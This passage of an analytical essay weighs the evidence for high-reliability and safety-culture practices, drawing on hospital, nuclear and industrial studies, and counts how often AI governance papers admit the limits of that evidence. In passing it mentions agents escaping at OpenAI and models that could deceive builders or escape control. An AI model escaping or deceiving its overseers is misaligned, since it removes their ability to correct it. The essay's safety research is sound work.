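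This is weak support for safety culture. Randall and colleagues ran four tests, and if the tests were independent and there were no real effects, there would still be about a 19% chance that at least one would look significant. Such comparisons can also mislead. They found that hospitals that provided more hours of nursing per patient had more harm, even after allowing for hospital size, probably because hospitals with sicker patients need more nurses.

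### The comparison at the veterans' hospitals

The VA's reviewers thought a randomised trial would be impractical and recommended introducing the principles at some hospitals before others. The VA did roughly this, starting at 18 facilities in 2019, adding 54 in 2020 and reaching the remaining 67 in 2021. *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework* (Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues, 2024) compared the first 18 with the other 121.

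Safety culture scores rose almost everywhere. At the first 18 sites, scores for openness about errors and fair treatment of people who make them rose somewhat more, and staff reported more events. But *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026), a review of eleven recent studies, found no significant difference in serious safety events. Less serious harm rose slightly at the first 18 sites and fell elsewhere.

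Morales and colleagues think better reporting probably explains that rise. This is plausible, but it makes the number of reported injuries a poor guide to whether patients became safer. The comparison had other weaknesses. The VA chose the first 18 facilities because they seemed most ready, with better safety records and more committed leaders. The other facilities started their own programmes within two years, and the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted all of them. Serious events are rare enough that the researchers could have missed a real improvement.

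*A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022) describes an earlier, more encouraging pilot at one VA hospital in Missouri, which ran from 2016 to 2018. Reports of minor events rose from 241 to 382 per 10,000 patients, while near misses that could have caused severe harm fell from 104 to 42. Better reporting alone should have raised both numbers. However, events that actually caused severe harm did not change significantly. In their discussion, Morales and colleagues count this hospital among those where serious events fell, but their table of results shows that only the near misses did.

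So far, hospital studies with better comparisons have tended to find smaller effects, or none. The principles seem to get people to report more, which is useful in itself, but hospitals cannot yet count on them to reduce deaths.

### What a clean record can rule out

Hospitals have enough serious events to study, but researchers may have no catastrophes to count. Suppose 25 organisations adopt high-reliability habits and each runs for twenty years without a catastrophe, giving 500 organisation-years of experience. As with the *Enterprise*'s landings, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of trials. This record therefore rules out only catastrophe rates above about 3/500, or 0.6% a year for each organisation.

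If ten AI companies each had a 0.6% annual risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years would be about 45%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 a year, researchers would need about 30,000 organisation-years without a catastrophe, which would take ten companies 3,000 years.

Comparing organisations that have these habits with ones that don't would not solve the problem. Suppose the habits halve the risk, from 0.6% to 0.3% a year. Over 500 organisation-years each, the group without the habits could expect three catastrophes and the group with them one or two. Chance could easily hide or reverse a difference that small. The calculation also assumes the risk stays constant, which is doubtful for companies whose models keep getting more capable.

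Researchers therefore study smaller, more frequent problems and hope that these have the same causes as catastrophes. Most of the evidence on safety culture comes from such studies.

### Culture scores at American nuclear plants

The most relevant study comes from the nuclear industry, for which the phrase "safety culture" was invented. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, used a survey of staff at 63 American nuclear sites, 97% of those then operating. Two of the three researchers worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the other for the industry's own safety body. From 2,876 usable replies, they gave each site a safety culture score based on 60 questions, such as whether nuclear safety took priority over production. They then compared the scores with eleven measures of performance in 2010, the year of the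 survey, and in 2011.

Sites with higher scores generally had fewer problems. The overall score correlated significantly with six of the eleven measures in 2010 and seven in 2011, with correlations between −0.26 and −0.45. A correlation of 0 means no link, and −1 is the strongest possible link between higher scores and fewer problems. Morrow and colleagues calculate that culture scores statistically accounted for 7–21% of the variation in most of the measures. For unplanned emergency shutdowns, the correlation was −0.37 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011.

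Staff filled in the survey in the middle of 2010, after some of that year's problems had already happened. People whose plant had just shut down unexpectedly or done badly in an inspection may have given their managers lower marks. The 2011 problems came after the survey, so they could not have affected the scores, but a plant with old equipment or poor managers could have scored low and had frequent problems in both years. Morrow and colleagues accept that their study cannot establish cause. No American reactor melted down in either year, so the study could not test whether culture prevents the worst accidents.

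A safety culture survey at an AI company could build on the questions that were most informative at the nuclear plants. Almost everyone at the plants agreed that raising safety concerns was their own responsibility, and sites' scores on this had little connection with their performance. Asking whether people at the plant promptly spotted and reported problems was more useful. Where staff gave poor ratings on this, the regulator received more complaints about the plant, both in the same year and the next. Morrow and colleagues also point out that nobody has established what score separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one.

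The overall score had no significant link with worker injuries in either year. This is awkward because most other research on safety culture measures safety by injuries.

### Injuries as a cause of bad survey results

That research mostly uses staff surveys of safety climate. The main summaries are three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies: Clarke (2006), Christian and colleagues (2009), and *Safety Climate and Injuries* by Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010). The table gives their average correlations as Morrow and colleagues report them. A minus sign means that a better climate goes with fewer accidents.

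| Meta-analysis | What it compared | Studies | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | Climate with earlier accidents | 25 | −0.22 |
| Clarke | Climate with later accidents | 6 | −0.35 |
| Christian and colleagues | Climate across an organisation or group with accidents and injuries | 6 | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | Climate across an organisation or group with injury rates | 11 | −0.24 |

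The average correlations are all in the same direction, but none is strong. If climate scores and injury rates both follow a bell curve, the correlation of −0.24 means that about 58% of workplaces with a below-average climate have an above-average injury rate, compared with 42% of the others. An inspector who relied on the survey to find the dangerous workplaces would often pick the wrong ones.

Many of these studies surveyed staff and then compared their answers with injuries from previous years. Beus and colleagues argue that such studies test whether injuries affect safety climate, rather than the reverse. Someone who has seen a colleague get hurt may well conclude that managers care little about safety. When Beus and colleagues separated these studies from those that counted injuries after the survey, injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than its climate predicted injuries.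 Clarke's figures suggest the opposite, but Clarke combined studies of individuals' opinions with studies of whole groups.

Injury records are unreliable too. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that workers may fail to report up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a bonus. If frightened staff at one factory report 10 of its 30 injuries in a year, and staff at another report 16 of 20, the second factory is safer but its records will make it look more dangerous. Studies that rely on such records could underestimate the benefits of a good climate.

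*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) studied fires and chemical releases, which are closer to industrial disasters than minor injuries are. It compared a survey of 7,728 employees at 62 sites of one multinational company with incidents in the year before and the year after. Sites where staff rated routine housekeeping more highly had fewer fires and releases in both years. The correlation between housekeeping ratings and the more serious releases in the following year was −0.42.

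One of the questions was whether operators could take immediate action, including shutting down, if safety devices failed. That power is very like the carrier sailor's power to halt flights. The answers had no significant link with fires or releases. With only 62 sites, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but the correlations with releases were all close to zero.

The positive results also need caution. Payne and colleagues calculated 96 correlations for releases alone. Seven looked significant, and about five would by chance. Four of the seven concerned housekeeping, so the link between housekeeping and releases may be real, but tidy sites may simply be the ones with enough staff and money.

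Payne and colleagues designed their study to examine incidents closer to disasters, but they had to leave out the worst ones, such as those causing more than $150,000 of property damage, because there were too few to analyse. The incidents they analysed were therefore much less severe than disasters.

### Whether the habits suit AI research

Some people who work on AI safety have turned to high-reliability research for practical advice and were unsure how much to trust it. One complaint is that *Managing the Unexpected*, the handbook that popularised the five principles, recommends many changes to an organisation's culture without making clear whether anyone had tried them and found that they worked. The hospital programmes have since provided some of that evidence, though it has the weaknesses described above.

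They also indicate roughly how long the changes take. Genesis took nine years to reduce its serious safety events to zero. Some people conclude that an AI company planning to be very careful once its models become dangerous should start changing its culture now. The results from Ohio and Nationwide suggest that a company might make real progress in two years, but AI companies release several generations of models in that time.

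A deeper objection is that high-reliability practices do not suit AI research. Carrier crews, air traffic controllers and nurses do much the same tasks every day, they know what a good result looks like, and many of their mistakes show up quickly. A checklist helps because people already understand the task well enough to write a good one. AI researchers are often trying something for the first time, and may not discover a mistake for months. If their company makes them follow checklists that do not fit their work, they may tick the boxes without thinking, find that skipping a step has no visible consequences, and get used to skipping steps. A practice meant to make the company more reliable would then encourage the normalisation of deviance.

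I think this is right about research but not about everything an AI company does. Staff repeatedly start long training runs, give agents access to the internet and release models, and they could write a sensible checklist for each task. For example, when OpenAI's researchers accidentally reversed the sign of a reward, a short trial run with a few known good and bad answers might have revealed the mistake before they left the model training overnight.

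Deference to expertise is also harder to apply at an AI company. On an aircraft carrier, the people who know most about an aircraft usually know most about how it could crash, but the best model builders may have thought little about how a model could deceive them or escape their control. A company that deferred to them in an emergency might be relying on the wrong experts. It would have to decide beforehand which experts to defer to for each kind of problem.

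Other sceptics doubt that AI companies have the conditions that sustain a safety culture in other industries. People in a dangerous industry usually agree about what the dangers are, but AI researchers do not. Pilots and reactor operators also face the risks themselves, while an AI accident may mostly hurt strangers, perhaps years later. Other safety cultures rely heavily on drills and other routines for present dangers, which do little for a danger that has not appeared yet. Settled habits are also hard to change, and AI companies took many of theirs from universities, where few researchers worry about the harm their work might do, and from start-ups, which value speed.

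Hospitals are a partial counterexample to this, because some seem to have improved even though their mistakes mostly hurt patients rather than staff. AI companies can also practise on more existing dangers than they could a few years ago. OpenAI's staff can study how their agents escaped, and staff at other companies can rehearse what they would do in the same situation. Even the sceptics suggest that risk analysis, audits and deliberate attacks on a company's own models could become routines that keep people focused on safety.

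Competing priorities may be a bigger obstacle. If managers tell staff that speed and safety both come first, staff can use either one as an excuse to neglect the other. The nuclear definition of safety culture avoids this by making safety the overriding priority, but an AI company racing its rivals would find that hard to accept. Staff will learn which comes first from what happens when a safety problem threatens a release date.

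### Cheap measures that do not depend on the theory

An AI company can adopt some of these practices without deciding whether the theory behind them is right. Staff cannot fix a fault that nobody tells them about, so a way to report problems without punishment is useful whether or not it explains why aircraft carriers are safe. Reviewing near misses is also useful either way. If a company had 200 near misses a year and each review took ten hours of staff time, the reviews would take 2,000 hours, or roughly one full-time job.

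A complete hospital programme costs much more. Nationwide Children's Hospital increased its quality improvement staff from 8 to 33 in five years, and their budget from $690,000 to $3.3 million. That would still be a small sum for a leading AI company. Delay would be a bigger burden if engineers had to stop work while someone investigated.

Cheap measures can also disappoint. At the Missouri hospital, reports of minor events rose by more than half, which gave staff more to read. If an AI company collects reports and does nothing about them, staff will probably stop sending them. Managers might also cite the reporting channel as proof of a good culture while refusing to delay anything. So the company should set a rule for who must respond to reports, how soon, and what work stops in the meantime.

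### What outsiders know about culture at AI companies

AI companies do not seem to have published any survey of safety climate that outsiders could compare with the nuclear one. Measure 8.3 of the European code gives anonymous staff surveys as an example of good practice but does not require companies to publish the results. Outsiders mostly have to rely on leaks, resignations and open letters, which come from people with strong views. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were self-selected, and their signatures do not show how many of their colleagues would feel able to halt a training run.

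A published survey would be a useful start, but a good score would not show that a company was safe. Kroll and colleagues warn that the elements of a safety culture do not reduce risk by predictable amounts, and Morrow and colleagues' results are consistent with that.

### A study that could settle part of the question

AI companies could run a better test than the hospitals did. For example, several companies could introduce the same practices, such as near-miss reviews and giving every engineer the power to halt an agent, in 40 teams. Researchers would choose 20 teams at random to start immediately, and the others would start a year later. Random choice would avoid the problem with the VA's programme, which started with the hospitals that were most ready, so nobody could tell how much of any difference came from the programme.

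The researchers would also need a measure of safety that did not depend on people's willingness to report problems. They could plant harmless faults, such as a test agent with permissions it should not have, and record how many each team caught and how quickly. With ten faults per team, each group would face 200. If the waiting teams caught 100 and the others caught 130, the difference would probably not be due to chance, unless a few unusually good teams accounted for most of it. The researchers could also compare how quickly the teams finished their ordinary work to see how much the practices slowed them down.

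This experiment would not show whether teams that catch more planted faults have fewer catastrophes. To get closer to an answer, researchers could investigate every serious real incident and look for the same practices at similar teams that had no incident, so that they don't study only successes. Companies would need to share records of incidents that never became public. Randomizing the order in which teams adopt new practices, at least, should be easy, because a company that introduces them one team at a time has to choose some order anyway.

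## How often the documents admit the limits of the evidence

The evidence for normal accident theory and for high-reliability practices is thin, but someone who reads only about AI may never learn this. One way to test this is to take a set of documents that borrow from safety research, or ask for what it recommends, and count how many warn that the evidence is weak or disputed.

### How the count works

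The set has eighteen documents. Eleven are papers and reports, by Maas, Dietterich, Critch and Krueger, Williams and Yampolskiy, Hendrycks and colleagues, CNAS, Simpson and colleagues, Dobbe, Brundage and colleagues, Kroll and colleagues, and Navaie. One is a 2023 essay by Arnold. The other six are Anthropic's 2024 reflections and its current policy, the current OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, the EU code and the NIST framework. Because the set is hand-picked, the totals don't show how often AI governance writing as a whole admits the limits of the evidence.

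Each document gets six codes:

- the theory it names
- whether it cites the original research or someone else's summary
- whether it states the borrowed claim as fact, attributes it to researchers or argues for it
- whether it concludes in favour of restraint, managed deployment or neither
- whether it states an evidence limit, meaning a reason to doubt the theory in the industries it came from
- whether it states a transfer limit, meaning a reason to doubt that the finding holds for AI

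Doubtful cases get the lower code, as in Navaie's scoring of papers on AI alignment. "Partial" means that the authors mention some of the doubts but miss important ones. The totals include only documents that make a claim from the research. A rule telling staff to report incidents, for example, makes no claim about what causes accidents.

The table shows the six documents with firm codes. An asterisk means the codes cover only part of the document: the section on organisational risks in Hendrycks and colleagues, and the executive summary and some appendices in Brundage and colleagues. The other twelve documents have only provisional codes, based on selected passages, and the totals exclude them.

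| Document | Theory named | Source | Form of claim | Conclusion | Evidence limit | Transfer limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietterich | Normal accidents, high reliability | Original | Attributed | Managed deployment | No | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues* | Normal accidents, high reliability, safety culture | Both | Attributed, then fact | Managed deployment | No | Yes |
| Dobbe | System safety | Original | Fact | Restraint for some uses | No | No |
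| Brundage and colleagues* | High reliability, safety culture | Both | Attributed and fact | Managed deployment | No | Partial |
| *Unsafe at any AUC* | All three, and system safety | Original | Argued | Managed deployment | Partial | Partial |
| Navaie | Normal accidents, high reliability | Original | Fact | Neither | No | Yes |

None of the six documents fully states a limit of the evidence, and one does so in part. If we exclude Dobbe, who relies on system safety rather than the three older bodies of research, that is one of five. More of the six state a limit on how well the research transfers to AI, two in full and two in part. Four favour managed deployment, one favours restraint for some uses, and one draws neither conclusion.

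No second person has checked these codes, and a few could reasonably change. Hendrycks and colleagues say that high-reliability practices are "not a panacea". This is coded as a transfer limit because they link it to the new risks from AI, but another coder might also call it an evidence limit. Dietterich mentions that the Berkeley studies were partly a reaction to Perrow, which a generous coder might treat as a sign of dispute. If both codes changed, three of the six documents would state an evidence limit at least in part. A coder who ignored partial limits would find none.

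Provisional coding suggests that Arnold states a limit to the evidence and Maas does not. Including both would bring the total to two of eight documents, counting one partial admission. Anthropic's 2024 reflections name no theory but state a limit on how far lessons transfer. Five of the remaining documents are rules or guidance and may be excluded from the count because they make no claims based on the research. Anthropic's current policy, for instance, mentions none of the theories. The other remaining documents, by Critch and Krueger, Williams and Yampolskiy, CNAS, and Simpson and colleagues, could each still change the total.

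### Why transfer limits are easier to admit

Authors often strengthen their case by admitting that lessons from other industries may not fully apply to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nuclear reactors still have accidents despite being built on well-understood theory, and that AI has no comparable theory. This difference is a reason to doubt that the nuclear industry's methods will be enough for AI, but it also gives readers more reason to worry about AI, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues want.

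Navaie also admits the limits of a comparison with aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. AI researchers cannot calculate such a figure, because they have no long record of failures and their systems keep changing. Navaie therefore calls the target a "motivating analogy" and concludes that safety claims about AI need stricter evidence than AI researchers usually provide.

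Admitting that the evidence is limited would help either argument less. If nobody knows whether high-reliability habits prevent catastrophes, it is harder to recommend them to AI companies. This may explain part of the difference between the two columns, but it does not show that anyone deliberately left out a doubt.

The way Hendrycks and colleagues qualify their claims is some evidence that they were not trying to make managed deployment look good. They first attribute to Perrow the view that accidents in complex systems are inevitable, but elsewhere in the same section they state it as fact. They are more careful about high-reliability practices, which support their own recommendations. If they had been trying to favor managed deployment, they would have had more reason to question Perrow.

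AI researchers are also used to admitting the limits of their own work. In Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine had a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk, a standard Navaie calls deliberately low. In a separate check of eight papers, none earned any credit for keeping a structured record of what was still unknown. But both checks concern the authors' own results. Authors may feel less responsible for the limits of findings they cite, since they did not do the research and readers can look it up.

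Dobbe, for example, warns that the paper is not comprehensive and that some obvious references are missing. But Dobbe also writes that the public would never have come to trust aeroplanes without system safety management, and cites nothing for this. The lack of support for that claim is a more serious problem than the missing references.

Of the documents, *Unsafe at any AUC* comes closest to admitting the limits of the evidence. It reports that Perrow and the high-reliability researchers disagree about whether extra controls help. It also warns that studies of risk reduction can observe failures but cannot confirm that a system without failures is safe. It recommends diverse teams but says that researchers have measured their effects on productivity and profit more often than on safety. This report codes the admission as only partial because the paper does not mention that high-reliability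 researchers mostly chose organisations they already thought were reliable.

The paper has doubts about Leveson's method but is less cautious about applying safety principles from other industries to AI. It argues that AI is not fundamentally different from other engineered systems. Its evidence for common principles across industries includes a study, which it describes as informal, of Google staff who had previously worked in safety-critical jobs.

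### A larger survey of nuclear analogies

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language articles and reports, then checked their reference lists for more. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear technology, its history or its regulation. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, and works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory. The second exclusion makes the survey more useful for finding lessons, but it may also leave out critics who reject the analogy in general terms.

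Hatz sorts the works into four groups:

- Early development covers the years when scientists first saw that an atomic bomb was possible and governments first tried to control it.
- International security covers arms races, deterrence and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.
- International institutions covers treaties and bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency.
- Domestic safety regulation covers nuclear power and other hazardous industries, including their regulators, liability rules and incident reports.

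Most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress how different AI is from nuclear technology. Authors repeatedly point out that software is harder to track than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that governments do not agree about the danger. These limits on applying lessons from nuclear governance to AI often count against the proposal, unlike the limits stated in Hendrycks and colleagues or Navaie. Writers will evidently state an inconvenient limit when the difference between two technologies is obvious.

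Some of the works also acknowledge the limits of the evidence. One notes that history provides no direct counterfactuals, so nobody can observe what a different policy in the 1940s would have done. Another warns against drawing general lessons from a single case. Hatz does not count how many works include such warnings, so the survey cannot be compared with the totals above.

The group on domestic safety regulation is closest to the research on industrial accidents. Hatz finds it "quite optimistic" because its authors think AI regulators can build on "proven frameworks" from other industries. They recommend a strong safety culture, among other things. "Proven" overstates the evidence for some parts of these frameworks, and Hatz does not examine whether anyone has shown that safety culture prevents accidents.

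Hatz mainly argues that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies differ a lot, because it can supply concepts, warn of past mistakes, or make an ambitious proposal easier to discuss. This is a good answer to people who dismiss the comparison because AI is not a bomb, but it is less helpful when the objection is that the evidence is limited.

Concepts from accident research hold up best when the evidence is weak. An AI company can use the idea of tight coupling to ask whether its staff could stop a faulty agent in time, even if Perrow was wrong about which industries have accidents. An ambitious proposal also needs little evidence to serve as a precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed, but it shows that a government once thought such control was worth proposing.

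Warnings are more vulnerable, because they depend on knowing why something failed. One work in the survey concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Another also lists Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics as causes. Anyone trying to avoid the same failure with AI would need to know which cause mattered most, since a fairer treaty might still have failed if the real obstacle was secrecy.

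Much of what AI writers take from accident research needs even stronger evidence, because they claim that particular habits or designs will make accidents rarer. If that is false, the advice may not work, even if the concepts are useful.

### Whether the missing caveats matter

Policy papers rarely review the evidence behind each citation, and they would be hard to read if they did. Brundage and colleagues cite more than 250 works. A 25-word caveat for each would add over 6,000 words, mostly about points that don't affect their proposal. Readers can also look up a source if they doubt it. So a missing caveat is a serious fault only if the paper's conclusion depends on the cited claim.

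The five documents that state no evidence limit differ in how much of their argument would still hold if the claim were false.

Navaie's case for independent checks of AI safety research would be almost as strong if high-reliability research were wrong that mindfulness keeps aircraft carriers safe. The case rests mainly on the finding that none of the ten papers in the pilot study cited an independent check, which would be a problem either way.

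Brundage and colleagues recommend assessing a company's culture, which assumes that a good culture makes accidents less likely. If that assumption is wrong, the recommendation loses its basis. Their case for outside auditors does not depend on any theory of accidents.

Hendrycks and colleagues could keep most of their practical measures even if high-reliability research were wrong. Companies would still have good reasons to release models in stages and let outsiders attack them first. The paper's suggestion that at least 30 per cent of a company's research scientists should work on reducing safety risks doesn't depend on studies of aircraft carriers either. But there would be much less support for its broader claim that organisational factors "can go a long way" towards reducing the risk of catastrophic accidents.

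Dobbe relies partly on a definition of safety, which accident statistics could not refute. But the advice to build simpler models needs evidence, because a simpler model might be easier to check and still make more mistakes. Engineers would have to show that the overall system was safer.

Dietterich's argument depends most on the five habits working, because his main rule is about which organisations are reliable enough to use AI. If the habits do not prevent catastrophes, a police force or navy could adopt all five and still be unable to use the technology safely. His paper is a short note with six references, so it is understandable that he did not review the evidence, but a reader who followed his advice would be relying on a claim he did not examine.

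By this test, the missing caveat threatens the main conclusion of one of the five documents, weakens part of the argument in three, and hardly matters in one. These are judgements, and someone who gave more weight to Dobbe's definition, for example, might count differently. They still suggest that simply counting missing caveats overstates the problem in some papers and understates it in others.

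Whether a document admits the limits of the evidence can change a regulator's decision. Suppose an AI system has a 1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, and a regulator will allow it only if the expected annual risk is below 0.6%. The developer promises to adopt high-reliability practices, which would halve the risk if they work and do nothing if they don't. A regulator who is 90% sure that they work would estimate the remaining risk at 0.55% and approve the system. One who had read that the evidence is weak, and was only 50% sure, would estimate it at 0.75% and refuse.

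Near-miss reports are useful whether or not the theory is right, so the same doubt would hardly affect a decision about them. Writers who add caveats should therefore say which recommendations depend on the disputed claim. Otherwise, companies may use the caveats as an excuse to ignore all the recommendations.

Navaie sensibly proposes that people should demand stronger evidence for a claim in AI safety research when being wrong would do more severe or less reversible harm. The same standard should apply to claims borrowed from other industries. An author who uses aircraft carriers to argue that a company can safely run a potentially catastrophic AI system should explain how well the evidence supports that conclusion, while one who uses them to illustrate a staff meeting can reasonably leave the dispute out.

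A document can admit the limits of its evidence briefly. Dietterich could have added one sentence on how researchers chose the organisations they studied, and an author writing now could add another on the mixed results from hospitals. Perrow's theory needs a similar warning when writers use it to argue for restraint.
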